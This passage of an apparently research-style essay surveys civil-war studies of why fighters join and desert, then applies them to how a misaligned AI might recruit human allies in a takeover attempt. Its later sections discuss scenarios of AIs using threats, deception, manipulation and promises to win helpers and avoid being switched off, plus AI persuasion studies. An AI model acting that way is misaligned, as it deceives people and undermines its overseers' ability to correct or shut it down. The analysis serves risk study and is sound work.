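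Protecting a whole village also brings back the free-rider problem. Kalyvas and Kocher describe rebels who offer protection as a club good, available only to members, but a militia that chases the FDLR away makes everyone in the village safer, including men who didn't join. Self-interested villagers would not join unless members got something extra. They may have, since Marchais and colleagues found that households in villages with their own militia suffered less sexual violence, and that members' households suffered less still.

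Village leaders also put pressure on people to join. After the 2011 withdrawal, public recruitment meetings became more common in Shabunda. Militia membership rose by about 43 points in villages that held a meeting and by 12 points in those that did not. Nearly all the men who joined for status or because of social pressure came from villages with meetings, and men who joined to protect the community were more than three times as common in those villages. Leaders may have called meetings where people were already willing to join, though Marchais and colleagues think leaders more likely called them where people were reluctant. The researchers accept that a meeting may also have taught people what to tell an interviewer, since men who had heard their chief speak about defending the village would know that this reason was respected.

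Joining also required less of these men than of full-time guerrillas. Seven in ten members of village militias kept another occupation, such as farming or mining, and members of the Raia Mutomboki were generally free to leave.

By 2013 the militia had nearly eliminated the FDLR threat it was formed to fight. If its members had wanted only safety from the FDLR, or only revenge on it, most of them could have gone home. Instead the movement spread into mineral-rich areas, taxed the mines, and split into rival factions that preyed on civilians. The interviews in South Kivu ended in September 2013, too early to show whether the men who had joined to protect their villages took part in these abuses or were replaced by others who did. Either way, a militia can continue after the original motive for joining is gone, so its later conduct is poor evidence of why people first joined.

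In Abkhazia, people facing the same danger disagreed about whom it threatened. Georgian forces entered this Black Sea region on 14 August 1992, and another force landed in the west the following night. The Abkhaz had few weapons and numbered 93,000, against 240,000 Georgians in Abkhazia and about five million people in Georgia. Shesterinina (2016), in *Collective Threat Framing and Mobilization in Civil War*, estimates that at least 13 percent of the Abkhaz took up arms. The figure is rough because she bases it on the number of Abkhaz dead and wounded, some of whom may not have been fighters. But many people clearly chose to fight for the weaker side. Others hid or fled, and a few joined the Georgians.

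Shesterinina argues that in the confusion of the first days, people did not know how much danger there was or whom it threatened, so they turned to people they trusted. National leaders described the invasion as an attack on the Abkhaz as a people, respected local figures passed this on, and families and friends decided together what to do. Those who saw the threat as aimed mainly at themselves tended to look for a way out, while those who saw it as aimed at their village or nation tended to fight.

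The simplest form of the security account does not easily explain why people in western Abkhazia joined an outnumbered force with few guns. Someone there who wanted only to survive had a better choice, because it was relatively easy to escape to Russia. It is also hard to measure fear by counting attacks, because the same attack frightened some people for themselves and others for the Abkhaz.

There is a risk of circularity, though, because a man who fled in 1992 will probably remember fearing for himself, and a man who fought will probably remember fearing for his people, whatever either thought at the time. Shesterinina did her fieldwork between 2010 and 2013, about two decades later, in a territory that has broken away from Georgia. Her book on the war draws on 150 interviews with people who took part and people who did not, which helps because she can compare the two groups. But 90 percent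 of the people she interviewed identified as Abkhaz, as Toal notes in his review, so the interviews are much weaker evidence of how Georgians living in Abkhazia understood the same days.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern outside civil wars among people who feel at one with a group, a state they call identity fusion. *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (2026) reviews research finding that strongly fused people go to extremes for their group mainly when they think it is threatened. The threat need not be to anyone's life, and rival football fans can be enough to make such people ready for violence. If so, the sense of danger that leads people to fight may have little to do with their own chance of dying.

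### Outrage and danger in Italy and Myanmar

Costalli and Ruggeri (2015), in *Indignation, Ideologies, and Armed Mobilization*, separate outrage from the ideas needed to direct it. In their theory, a shocking event first provokes indignation, which detaches people from a way of life they had accepted. Political organisers then explain what was wrong with that way of life and describe an alternative. Finally, a radical ideology draws people towards an armed group by giving them rules to live by and a plan of action that includes violence.

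Costalli and Ruggeri tested this on the Italian resistance to the Fascists and the Germans between September 1943 and April 1945, a conflict with more than 100,000 casualties. First they compared the number of partisan bands in each province. Then they used the records of individual partisans, and of people the Fascist police had been watching, to study how many took up arms in different parts of Cuneo and Savona, two neighbouring northern provinces where the resistance was strong. In both analyses, they found more mobilisation where there was more indignation and where there were networks with a radical ideology. Networks with other ideologies did not have the same effect.

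Nobody surveyed Italians' feelings in 1943, so any measure of indignation has to come from local conditions or events, and events that outrage people often frighten them too. The result for ideology is more useful, because people who only wanted protection should have gone to anyone able to provide it, whatever their politics. But radicals may also have been better at providing it. People who had spent years hiding from the Fascist police knew how to run safe houses and keep secrets, and a frightened man might have valued that more than their doctrine. Costalli and Ruggeri also interviewed former partisans to find out how ideas and emotions had worked in practice.

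In Myanmar, outrage and personal danger increased at different times. The army seized power in February 2021. It tolerated peaceful protests for a few days, then committed atrocities against the protesters (USIP 2022). Many people took up arms, and some formed local militias called People's Defense Forces. Barli, a first-year literature student, saw soldiers kill some of his friends at the protests, and by September he was armed. He told Radio Free Asia, "There is no justification for threatening unarmed people with weapons." He gave a moral reason, but as a protester he was also in danger.

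Three years later, in February 2024, the army announced a national draft, which gave even people who had kept away from politics a reason to fear for themselves. Karen News' *Resistance Forces Unite Efforts to Aid Evasion of Conscription Law* (2024) reports that within a month, 41 resistance groups had offered to help people avoid the draft and to move them to areas the resistance held. This is close to the situation Kalyvas and Kocher describe.

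The Japan Times (2024) reported that two young women responded by going to the jungle to fight, while two men in their thirties fled to Thailand. Others may have joined militias for safety. DVB, a Burmese news organisation, reported that young people in the town of Hpa-An were joining two local militias, the BGF and the DKBA, and that people had to look for substitutes to hire for the draft. If the recruits were avoiding conscription, they resemble the young Frenchmen who joined the Milice to escape labour service in Germany.

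Staying out of Myanmar's war became harder. Burma News International's *Conscripts Make Up Over 70 Percent of Myanmar Junta's Frontline Troops* describes a July 2026 roster on which 109 of the 152 people one infantry battalion had sent to the front were conscripts. The roster covers only that battalion and came through an officer who had defected to the opposition. But if it is typical, a young man who avoided the resistance could easily end up at the front for the junta.

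Khin Yi Yi Zaw (2026), in *An army of unwilling soldiers*, reports that by November 2026 resistance groups were attracting fewer volunteers, even as the army forced civilians, some of them under age, into its ranks. The security account might suggest a surge of volunteers instead, but the decline is consistent with both accounts. The resistance was losing bases that autumn, and people seeking safety have little reason to join a group that cannot protect them. People who take pride in acting together also have less to be proud of when they are losing. Or the angriest people may have joined years earlier, leaving fewer to recruit.

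News reports cannot settle which of these explanations is right, because they do not measure how many people joined for each reason. The draft's age limits would allow a good test. People just below and just above the upper limit lived through the same coup and saw the same killings, but only the younger group risked conscription. If recruitment to the resistance in 2024 rose only among people young enough to be drafted, the main cause was probably fear for themselves. If it rose about equally in both groups, the main cause was more likely outrage at the draft, or fear for younger relatives and neighbours.

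## Whether the motive for joining predicts loyalty

An armed group has to keep its recruits as well as attract them. A deserter can tell the enemy where the camp is, and losing a few members can destroy a small band. Each explanation of why people join implies a prediction about who will leave. People who joined for safety should leave when another side, or no side, becomes safer. People who joined for money should leave when another side pays better, and people who joined out of conviction should stay even when the war is going badly.

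*Good Times and Bad Apples* (2020) applies this reasoning to periods when a government tolerates a rebel group. It argues that only committed people join while rebel life is dangerous, but a truce attracts people who want comfort and a little money, and who later desert, change sides or abuse civilians. *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* makes a similar argument about opportunists attracted by money. The security account, however, concerns people who join because home is dangerous. Someone who fled a massacre may stay much longer than a recruit who came for comfort, because they may have nowhere to return to.

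### Who left the Colombian guerrillas

Oppenheim and colleagues tested the predictions about pay and belief using an early 2008 survey of former fighters in Colombia. They looked at 582 people who had first joined left-wing guerrillas. Of these, 506 had demobilised, that is, surrendered to the government in return for benefits, and 27 had switched to the right-wing paramilitaries. The army had captured the other 49, whom Oppenheim and colleagues treated as typical of guerrillas who stayed.

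Respondents gave their most important reason for joining. About 14 percent named the group's ideology and 17 percent economic need, which covered poverty, a lack of other work and promises of money. The table compares the respondents who gave each of these reasons with everyone else. A figure of 3.8 means they had 3.8 times as many leavers per captured fighter as everyone else, after adjusting for sex, education, year of birth and age at joining. An asterisk marks a figure statistically indistinguishable from 1, which would mean no difference.

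| Main reason for joining | Demobilised | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 0.83* | 0.17 |
| Economic need | 1.61* | 3.83 |

People who had joined out of conviction hardly ever switched to the enemy, but they were not clearly less likely to demobilise. People who had joined out of economic need were more likely to switch sides, which fits the idea that money motivated them, since the paramilitaries, unlike the FARC, paid wages. But they were not clearly more likely to demobilise, although the government offered benefits for that too.

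The estimates for side-switching depend on very few people. The estimate implies that about one of the 27 side-switchers was a believer, compared with about four if believers had been as common among them as in the whole sample.

Belief seems to have mattered most when people were under attack. The survey asked respondents how besieged they had felt by the armed forces, on a scale from 0 to 4. Believers were no less likely than others to switch sides if they had not felt besieged at all, but the estimates imply a ratio of 0.04 for believers relative to others among those who had felt most besieged.

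Feeling besieged did not in itself make people more likely to leave, which counts against the prediction about safety. But the comparison group was captured fighters, whom the army had probably put under more pressure than most loyal guerrillas, so the comparison could hide a tendency for pressure to drive people out. Oppenheim and colleagues also did not look separately at people who had joined for safety.

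Their best-known finding is that believers leave when their group breaks its own principles. The FARC claimed to defend the peasantry and taught its recruits not to rob peasants. Every believer who said their group took goods from peasants by force had demobilised or switched sides. The estimated effects are enormous, with ratios of about 41,000 and 171,000, because none of these believers had been captured. Only 6.5 percent of the sample, about 38 people, reported such robbery. If believers were as common among them as in the whole sample, about five of them were believers. The army had captured only one in twelve of the sample, so even if robbery made no difference, there would be a 64 percent chance that none of the five had been captured.

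The finding that political training kept economic recruits from leaving has the same weakness. The article gives two figures for the share of fighters who had attended political meetings, 78 and 88 percent, so only about 12 to 22 of the economic recruits had no training. The ratios are again so large that probably none of these recruits was among the captured fighters, but only one or two would have been expected. The estimates also imply that, even among trained fighters, economic recruits were nearly five times as likely as others to switch sides.

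The effect of training is more believable among people who joined for other reasons. Those who attended meetings were about an eighth as likely to switch sides as those who didn't, though this may be partly because people who left early had less time to attend any.

Economic recruits were also less likely to leave if their group robbed peasants. That would be expected if they shared in the proceeds, but probably only six or seven people were in this category, and the survey question was about how the group got its supplies, not whether its fighters kept anything for themselves.

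### Pay, belief and punishment

If believers also quit, their reason for joining cannot fully explain who stays. In Scott Gates's 2002 model of rebel organisations, joining and staying are separate decisions. Gates and Nordås (2014), in *Recruitment, Retention, and Religion in Rebel Groups*, restate the model and give more weight to rewards other than money. A person joins if membership offers more than his best alternative. Once inside, he compares the value of obeying with that of disobeying or deserting, given the chance of punishment. A leader has to satisfy both conditions, and an offer that attracts a recruit may not keep him.

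In simplified form, let *w* be what a member gains from each month of service, including pay, comradeship and belief in the cause. If he deserts, he gains *g* at once, and then *x* in each later month until the group catches him. *P* is the chance each month that it catches and kills him, after which he gains nothing. *d* is how much he values next month compared with this one. He stays if

*w* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *g* + *d*(1 − *P*)*x* / (1 − *d*(1 − *P*))

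The left side is the value of serving indefinitely, and the right side is the value of leaving. Suppose a deserter gets a government reward worth 20 points and then 12 points a month at home, and he values each month at nine-tenths of the one before. (These numbers and those in the table are invented.)

| Member | Pay and supplies per month | Belief and comradeship per month | Monthly chance of punishment | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
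|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist in good times | 9 | 1 | 10% | 100 | 71 |
| Opportunist when supplies run short | 4 | 1 | 10% | 50 | 71 |
| Believer when supplies run short | 4 | 6 | 10% | 100 | 71 |
| Believer who has lost hope | 4 | 2 | 10% | 60 | 71 |
| Forced recruit under close watch | 4 | 0 | 40% | 40 | 34 |

Opportunists stay as long as supplies last, and people who joined out of conviction leave once they lose hope. Forced recruits get the least from the group but stay because they would probably die if they left.

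Belief and punishment are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Gates and Nordås assume that a group can more easily catch members who have close ties to it, because other people will notice what they do. A close-knit group of believers may therefore lose few members partly because its members find it hard to leave unnoticed.

In the wartime version of the model, a member also considers his chances of survival. If he goes home, both armies may hunt him. If he changes sides, his new comrades can protect him, but his old ones may try to kill him. Gates and Nordås conclude that a slight military advantage can be enough to attract a recruit, but a group needs a much larger advantage to keep him from changing sides.

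People who joined to stay alive may stay even when they would be safer elsewhere, because leaving is itself dangerous. According to Gates and Nordås, state forces in Sierra Leone killed rebel deserters more often than not on first contact.

The model also shows that paid recruits are a risk for a poor group, because a richer government can outbid a rebel leader who is already offering all she can. She does better not to recruit people whose loyalty depends on the highest offer. But as with Wood's model of defiance, one can explain almost any outcome by assuming the right values. A better test is what members do when the rewards, beliefs or punishments change.

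### The decline of the FARC

Military defeat changed all three in Colombia. Nussio and Ugarriza, in *¿Por qué los rebeldes dejan de luchar?* (2022; first published in English in *International Security*, 2021), studied 19,504 people whom the Colombian defence ministry certified as FARC deserters between August 2002 and August 2017. The total is nearly as large as the FARC's armed membership in 2002, about 21,000, because it includes some part-time militia members and the group replaced its losses quickly. More than a quarter of the deserters had served for less than a year.

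Nussio and Ugarriza argue that a group in decline has less to offer its members, seems less likely to win and has more trouble controlling them, so members' personal wishes, such as going home to their families, become more important. To test this, they examined the three months after the army killed one of five senior FARC leaders or carried out one of two major hostage rescues. They compared the departments (Colombia's main regions) where the FARC had fought most before 2002 with the other departments.

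After a leader's death, monthly desertions per department rose by about 2.2 more in the FARC's areas than elsewhere. After a rescue, they rose by 3.8 more. The average for all departments was 3.1 a month, so Nussio and Ugarriza conclude that desertions roughly doubled in the FARC's areas. That estimate may be too high, because desertions there were probably above average to begin with. If nearly all deserters came from those areas, which made up about half the departments, the average there was about 6 a month. The increase would then be roughly a third after a leader's death and 60 percent after a rescue.

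Desertions also rose when the FARC's income from coca had probably fallen. When the dollar was worth 1,000 pesos less, which reduced the value of cocaine exports in Colombia, the FARC's areas had about 2.4 more desertions a month per department, relative to other areas. But Nussio and Ugarriza found no link with the price of coffee, which affects what people can earn outside the group, or with the government's large Christmas campaigns urging guerrillas to desert. Members seem to have left because the FARC had less to offer rather than because their options elsewhere had improved.

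Army reports on interviews with about 840 FARC deserters show how defeat affected ordinary members. After an air strike killed Mono Jojoy, a widely admired commander, in 2010, each unit had to find its own supplies. Some deserters said they had stopped believing the FARC could win, including a man who left after eighteen years because he thought he was risking his life for nothing. The FARC also retreated into areas where it had little support, and it treated civilians there worse. Some deserters thought this betrayed its ideology. A losing group may therefore be more likely to break the principles that its believers joined to defend.

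The evidence on punishment fits the argument less well. Nussio and Ugarriza expected defeat to weaken the FARC's control over its members, but its commanders became harsher. Five days after the army killed the FARC's top leader, Alfonso Cano, in November 2011, a commander ordered a subordinate to kill anyone who tried to leave. In Gates's model, a greater risk of punishment for desertion makes people stay. But FARC commanders also executed people based on rumours, and some members deserted because they expected their own side to kill them.

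When the ministry asked deserters why they had left, 32 percent cited abuse within the group and another 32 percent cited a wish to change their lives. Only 8 percent cited military pressure, although the timing suggests that it affected many more. People can evidently give a sincere reason for leaving without mentioning what made them act on it. Four percent of ordinary members cited disagreement with the group, compared with 10 percent of those with some authority over others, who may have cared more about its politics or known more about its leaders.

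Nussio and Ugarriza did not compare deserters by their motives for joining, so their study cannot show whether those who joined out of conviction stayed longer than others. It does show that events long after a fighter joined can affect whether he stays.

### Motives that change after joining

Gates (2017), in *Membership matters*, writes that groups that relied on forced recruitment have kept their members at least as well as groups of volunteers. This makes forced recruits the hardest case for predicting loyalty from the motive for joining, since one would expect them to desert at the first opportunity. Gates and Nordås cite an estimate that 90 percent of Renamo's recruits in Mozambique were forced.

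Terror is part of the explanation. In Uganda, the Lord's Resistance Army made newly abducted children kill a boy who had tried to escape. One girl who took part knew him from her village. The children learned from the killing what would happen if they ran. Some groups also make recruits attack their own relatives or neighbours, so that they will be too ashamed or frightened to go home.

Gates and Nordås also draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's distinction between compliance, identification and internalisation. A recruit may at first obey to avoid punishment, then because he values belonging to the group, and finally because he accepts its ideas. People who have given up a great deal for a cause also have a reason to believe in it, because otherwise they would have to admit they suffered for nothing. Political training may speed up the change. Oppenheim and colleagues cite research by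 Kristine Eck, who found that training by Nepal's Maoist rebels helped reduce desertion.

Low desertion is weak evidence that forced recruits have come to believe in the cause, since the forced recruit in the table stays without believing in it. Their behavior when nobody can punish them for leaving would be more informative. Those who had only been complying should go home, while those who had come to share the group's aims should be more willing to keep serving.

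### Who is missing from the surveys

Surveys of former fighters leave out people who are still fighting and people who died, and believers may be especially likely to die, as Viterna suspected in El Salvador. *A cause to fight* (2025) examines biographical data on the British Battalion, which fought for the Republic in the Spanish Civil War. It finds that more ideologically committed volunteers gave up more income to enlist, tried harder in combat and received riskier tasks. If the same was true in Colombia, some of the most loyal guerrillas died before they could be surveyed.

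Riskier tasks could also make capture more likely, which would distort Oppenheim and colleagues' comparison. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 loyal guerrillas are believers, and that the army captures 10 percent of the believers and 5 percent of the others. A third of the captured fighters would then be believers, although only a fifth of all loyal guerrillas are. Believers would look half as likely as others to switch sides even if the two groups were equally likely to do so.

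Oppenheim and colleagues checked whether captured fighters had less military training than the others or came from particular areas, and found no significant differences. They could not compare the captured fighters with guerrillas who were still fighting. All the captured fighters surveyed had entered the government's reintegration programme, which the most committed prisoners may have refused to join.

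One part of their result does not depend on the captured fighters, so it avoids this problem. Dividing the two figures for ideology in their table shows that, among people who left, believers were about a fifth as likely as others to have joined the enemy instead of demobilising. This is better evidence that belief discourages betrayal than that it prevents people from leaving.

This finding still depends on former fighters accurately reporting why they joined. Oppenheim and colleagues point out that many people admitted joining from economic need, which would be surprising if former fighters usually claimed nobler motives than they had. But people may also change their account of why they joined to fit how they left. A former guerrilla who went on to fight for the paramilitaries has good reason to say that he never believed in the guerrillas' cause. If only three of the 27 side-switchers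 did this, it would explain the whole difference between the one believer implied by the estimate and the four expected.

The best evidence would be what recruits said when they enlisted, before they knew how their service would end. Guerrilla groups have good reason not to keep such records. After the army captured several of the FARC's computers in 2008, the group's central command ordered its units to destroy their archives.

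## Which motives a misaligned AI could use, and which it would meet

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers fear that such a system could try to take power from humanity, and several published scenarios assume that some people would help it. These helpers would be choosing a side in a conflict, so research on civil wars may help explain why they would do it and how loyal they would be. None of the scenarios below draws on that research. Applying it to them is an inference, and no one has yet observed a case that could test it.

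### Scenarios with human allies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asked what would happen if many AI systems, no more capable than people, worked together to overthrow humanity. He left aside whether they would want to. He estimated that whoever built the first such system would have enough computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. People could still switch off the machines, so he thought the AIs might look for human allies to help them survive. They might win those allies through manipulation, deception, threats or "genuine promises" of better treatment once the AIs were in charge.

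A misaligned AI could threaten people, which appeals to the security motive, as forced recruitment does. It could promise them better treatment, which is a delayed reward. It could also deceive them, in which case they may not know they have taken a side. All three methods can work on people who don't think the AI is in the right.

Karnofsky mentions civil wars only to make a point about timing. He writes that discontented people mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to act together and win. He compares the AIs to the rebels and doesn't discuss what motivates their human helpers. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky's essay, objects that it leaves out geopolitics. This omission matters for motives too, because a person might help an AI to hurt a rival government, much as the Vietnamese debtor informed on his creditors.

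Gizmodo described a paper for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit in which people help an AI out of conviction. These "AI sympathizers" see advanced machines as a stage of evolution and set an AI free. The article called anything like this highly unlikely with the technology of the time.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) makes a more careful argument that a willing ally might accept. It suggests that one person using AI to seize the world could be worse than AI systems seizing it themselves, partly because future AIs may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. Forethought presents this as a rough note and treats AI takeover as a serious risk, so it is not calling on anyone to help. But a person who believed the argument and thought a human dictator was the likely alternative could side with an AI for moral reasons.

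### What security and pay would require

Each motive depended on certain conditions in civil wars, and an AI could not meet all of them at the same time.

| Motive | What it required in civil wars | When an AI might meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Danger in staying out, and protection for those who joined | Late, once it had physical power |
| Pay | Money, and a way to deliver it | Once it controlled money |
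| Conviction | A cause that people could believe in | Possibly from the start |

At first, staying out of an AI's bid for power would carry little danger, while helping it could mean prison. People who cared only about their own safety would therefore refuse to help, or report the AI. That would change only if the AI could both harm people in general and protect its helpers, as a rebel group must do to attract people who join for safety. An AI that could do both would already have much of the power it needed allies to get.

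The motive could take effect somewhat earlier if people expected the AI to win. Like the Vietnamese peasants Maranto and Tuchman studied, they might care who was going to win and want to be on good terms with the likely victor early. But the promise Karnofsky describes would be hard to believe, because once in charge, the AI would no longer need its helpers, and nobody could make it keep its word. As with the promises of Weinstein's rebel leaders, people would need some other reason to trust it. The AI would also have to limit the promise to its helpers, because people could simply wait if it was going to treat everyone well.

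An AI could threaten one person without endangering everybody, so this kind of threat could come earlier. But the victim would be living in a place the AI's opponents controlled, where he could ask the authorities for protection. Kalyvas found that rebels have trouble coercing civilians under those conditions.

Pay could matter sooner than security, since Karnofsky expects AIs with human skills to be able to earn large amounts. People recruited this way would probably not be very loyal, judging by how readily Colombian guerrillas who had joined from economic need changed sides. A government could outbid the AI for them, and even one informer might expose the whole effort. Many people might also take the money without knowing whom they were working for, which would make them employees rather than allies.

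### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Conviction requires neither territory nor money, and some people already care a great deal about particular AI systems. In August 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, replaced its GPT-4o model with a newer one. Thousands of users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts from a nine-day period. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

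Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts, which came from only 381 accounts, show that the two occurred together, but not that one caused the other.

OpenAI restored the model within days. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time the company went ahead.

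Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied a much larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 29 percent the rights of users. Users made demands in 27,560 posts. In 46 percent of these they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 percent they wanted access to the model. They raised rights and welfare, a category that included the rights of humans as well as those of AI, in only 12 percent, or under 6 percent of all the posts with enough content to classify. These figures are approximate because Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts and has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts.

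The protesters took little risk, and they addressed their demands to a company. Wu also warns that people who post under a hashtag are not a representative sample of users. The campaign is therefore good evidence that people can become loyal to an AI system, but very weak evidence that they would break the law for one.

A member of OpenAI's technical staff had publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model", and OpenAI had withdrawn one version of it for flattering users too much. People still campaigned for GPT-4o, some of them because of its warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to users' emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. This could happen even if the model had no plan to win allies. The users' attachment resembles the loyalty of a man who feeds a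 guerrilla because they are cousins, and it wouldn't require any general belief about AI.

### Moral status and welcome successors

A broader cause might be that AI systems have interests and people are mistreating them. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17 percent of Americans think some current AIs are sentient, much the same as in 2021. Sympathy has declined over those five years. The share who say sentient AIs would deserve respect fell from 75 to 64 percent, and support for welfare standards from 59 to 51 percent.

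In the same results, 85 percent wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Since 64 percent wanted respect for sentient AIs, at least 49 percent must have wanted both. People can care about AI welfare without siding with a misaligned AI. Someone who supports welfare standards is asking for a rule, and may be as opposed as anyone to a system that deceives its developers. An AI could also be sentient or misaligned without being both.

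People who build AI are also divided over whether AI models will ever need protections like human rights. Among the practitioners in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 42 percent strongly rejected the claim that they will, 17 percent rejected it less firmly, 21 percent were neutral, and about a fifth were open to it.

A few prominent technologists go further and welcome AI succeeding humanity. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a central method for training AI, has said that we "should not resist succession". Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called attempts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist". These are opinions about the long-run future, and holding them is very different from helping a particular AI seize power. But an AI might not need to deceive people who hold them. Most other sympathisers would probably have misunderstood the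 AI they were defending, because a misaligned AI has goals that its users would reject if they knew about them. The limited evidence from Colombia suggests that believers leave when their group breaks its principles. If so, these sympathisers could abandon the AI once they saw its real goals.

### The dispute over model welfare

In 2026 two AI companies disagreed publicly about whether to take the interests of AI systems seriously. Anthropic trains its AI model Claude on a document called a constitution, in which the company says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally. In September Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, objected in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He argues that AIs are not conscious, that Claude's expressions of doubt about its own status merely reflect its training, and that an AI trained to think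 it may have rights could be impossible to control.

On 8 October Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which Shanklin reported the same day in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026). The rule took effect on 12 November. Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026) notes that it exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. The dispute resumed around the start of December, when Suleyman criticised Anthropic's approach in a podcast interview that TechSpot covered in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). He said Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

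Suleyman worries mainly about how the AI would behave, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth also worries about how people would react. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises his view, people who wrongly see AI as conscious could get in the way of efforts to control it for safety. If many people thought shutting down a system was like killing someone, a shutdown for good safety reasons could outrage them.

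But the same work also cites the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who argues for extending moral consideration to every being that might be sentient. If some AI systems can suffer, ignoring their suffering would do real harm, and their defenders would have a just complaint. If a company treats its models decently, fewer people might feel that the models need rescuing. Karnofsky thought that AIs might deserve rights and that a compromise respecting those rights would be good, though he did not expect AIs that had already won to compromise. Nobody has measured whether welfare policies create more sympathisers than they satisfy. Moral concern has declined since 2021, which does not suggest a growing movement so far.

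### How far persuasion could go

An AI might also try to create conviction by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters, in text conversations with British participants. The AI systems were more persuasive in every comparison except when the researchers made one write as briefly and slowly as a person. Their advantage seems to have come from how many factual claims, accurate or not, they could fit into a conversation.

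The same researchers also gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither effect was detectable four and a half months later. Among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9.

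Those participants had been paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 Americans an assistant to use for several weeks, then instructed some of the assistants to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had moved by about 1 percentage point, which chance could explain, compared with 21 points after a single open conversation.

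One reason for the gap is that 40 percent of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to prompt more talk about economics. But that explains only part of it. On the study's broader measure, the covert chatbot had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open one 0.36. If the covert chatbot had no effect on people who never saw the argument, it moved the others by about 0.057, still only a sixth as much as the open conversation. A passing remark evidently persuades people much less than a discussion does. Velez and colleagues add that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash.

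The two studies are therefore compatible. AI can be very persuasive once somebody agrees to a conversation, but few people have such conversations by chance.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In the earlier paper *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a short talk with an AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. It might therefore be easier for an AI to mobilise existing sympathisers than to create new ones.

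Signing a petition takes only a name and an email address, and the researchers acknowledge that the actions they studied required little of participants. No persuasion study has tested whether an AI could get people to risk prison or death, and an ethical study could hardly do so.

### What a misaligned AI would meet

Stopping a misaligned AI would be a very large public good, so its opponents would face a free-rider problem, while the AI could in principle reward only its helpers. But its opponents would have governments, which can tax and conscript. They might also have the motives that led people to join dangerous movements without any reward, such as outrage at harm and the pride in acting together that Wood found in El Salvador. Defence of community may be the strongest of these motives, as it seems to have been in eastern Congo.

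These motives depend on people seeing the danger, agreeing on its source and, as in Abkhazia, feeling that it threatens their whole community. An AI that killed people openly would give almost everyone a common enemy, but one that did harm slowly or through institutions people trusted might provoke very little resistance.

Many Americans are already uneasy about AI. In September 2026, 73 percent were concerned about it as a possible threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The next month, 64 percent agreed that it is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). YouGov (2026) found that 58 percent had little or no trust in AI. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report that 69 percent expect AI to weaken the bonds between people and 64 percent expect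 it to undermine their sense of purpose.

Some people have acted on their complaints. On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, Americans voted on 41 local measures about restricting data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly every one. Wood would expect this kind of success to draw more people in, because it shows residents that they can defeat a powerful company.

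But voting and answering a pollster are safe and take little effort, so neither shows who would take a risk. The votes took place only where somebody had got a measure on the ballot, and opponents complained about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B. The polls also show limits to the hostility. Most Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), about half disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. Nearly two-thirds of the adults in Rainie and Anderson's poll had used an AI model like ChatGPT in the past week.

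Existing grievances could lead people to join either side, depending on whom they blame. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity, and the voters were opposing companies. Anger at an AI company would not necessarily turn into anger at an AI that had escaped from it. Some people might even see the AI as an ally against the company, at least until it harmed them.

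### Punishing suspected sympathisers

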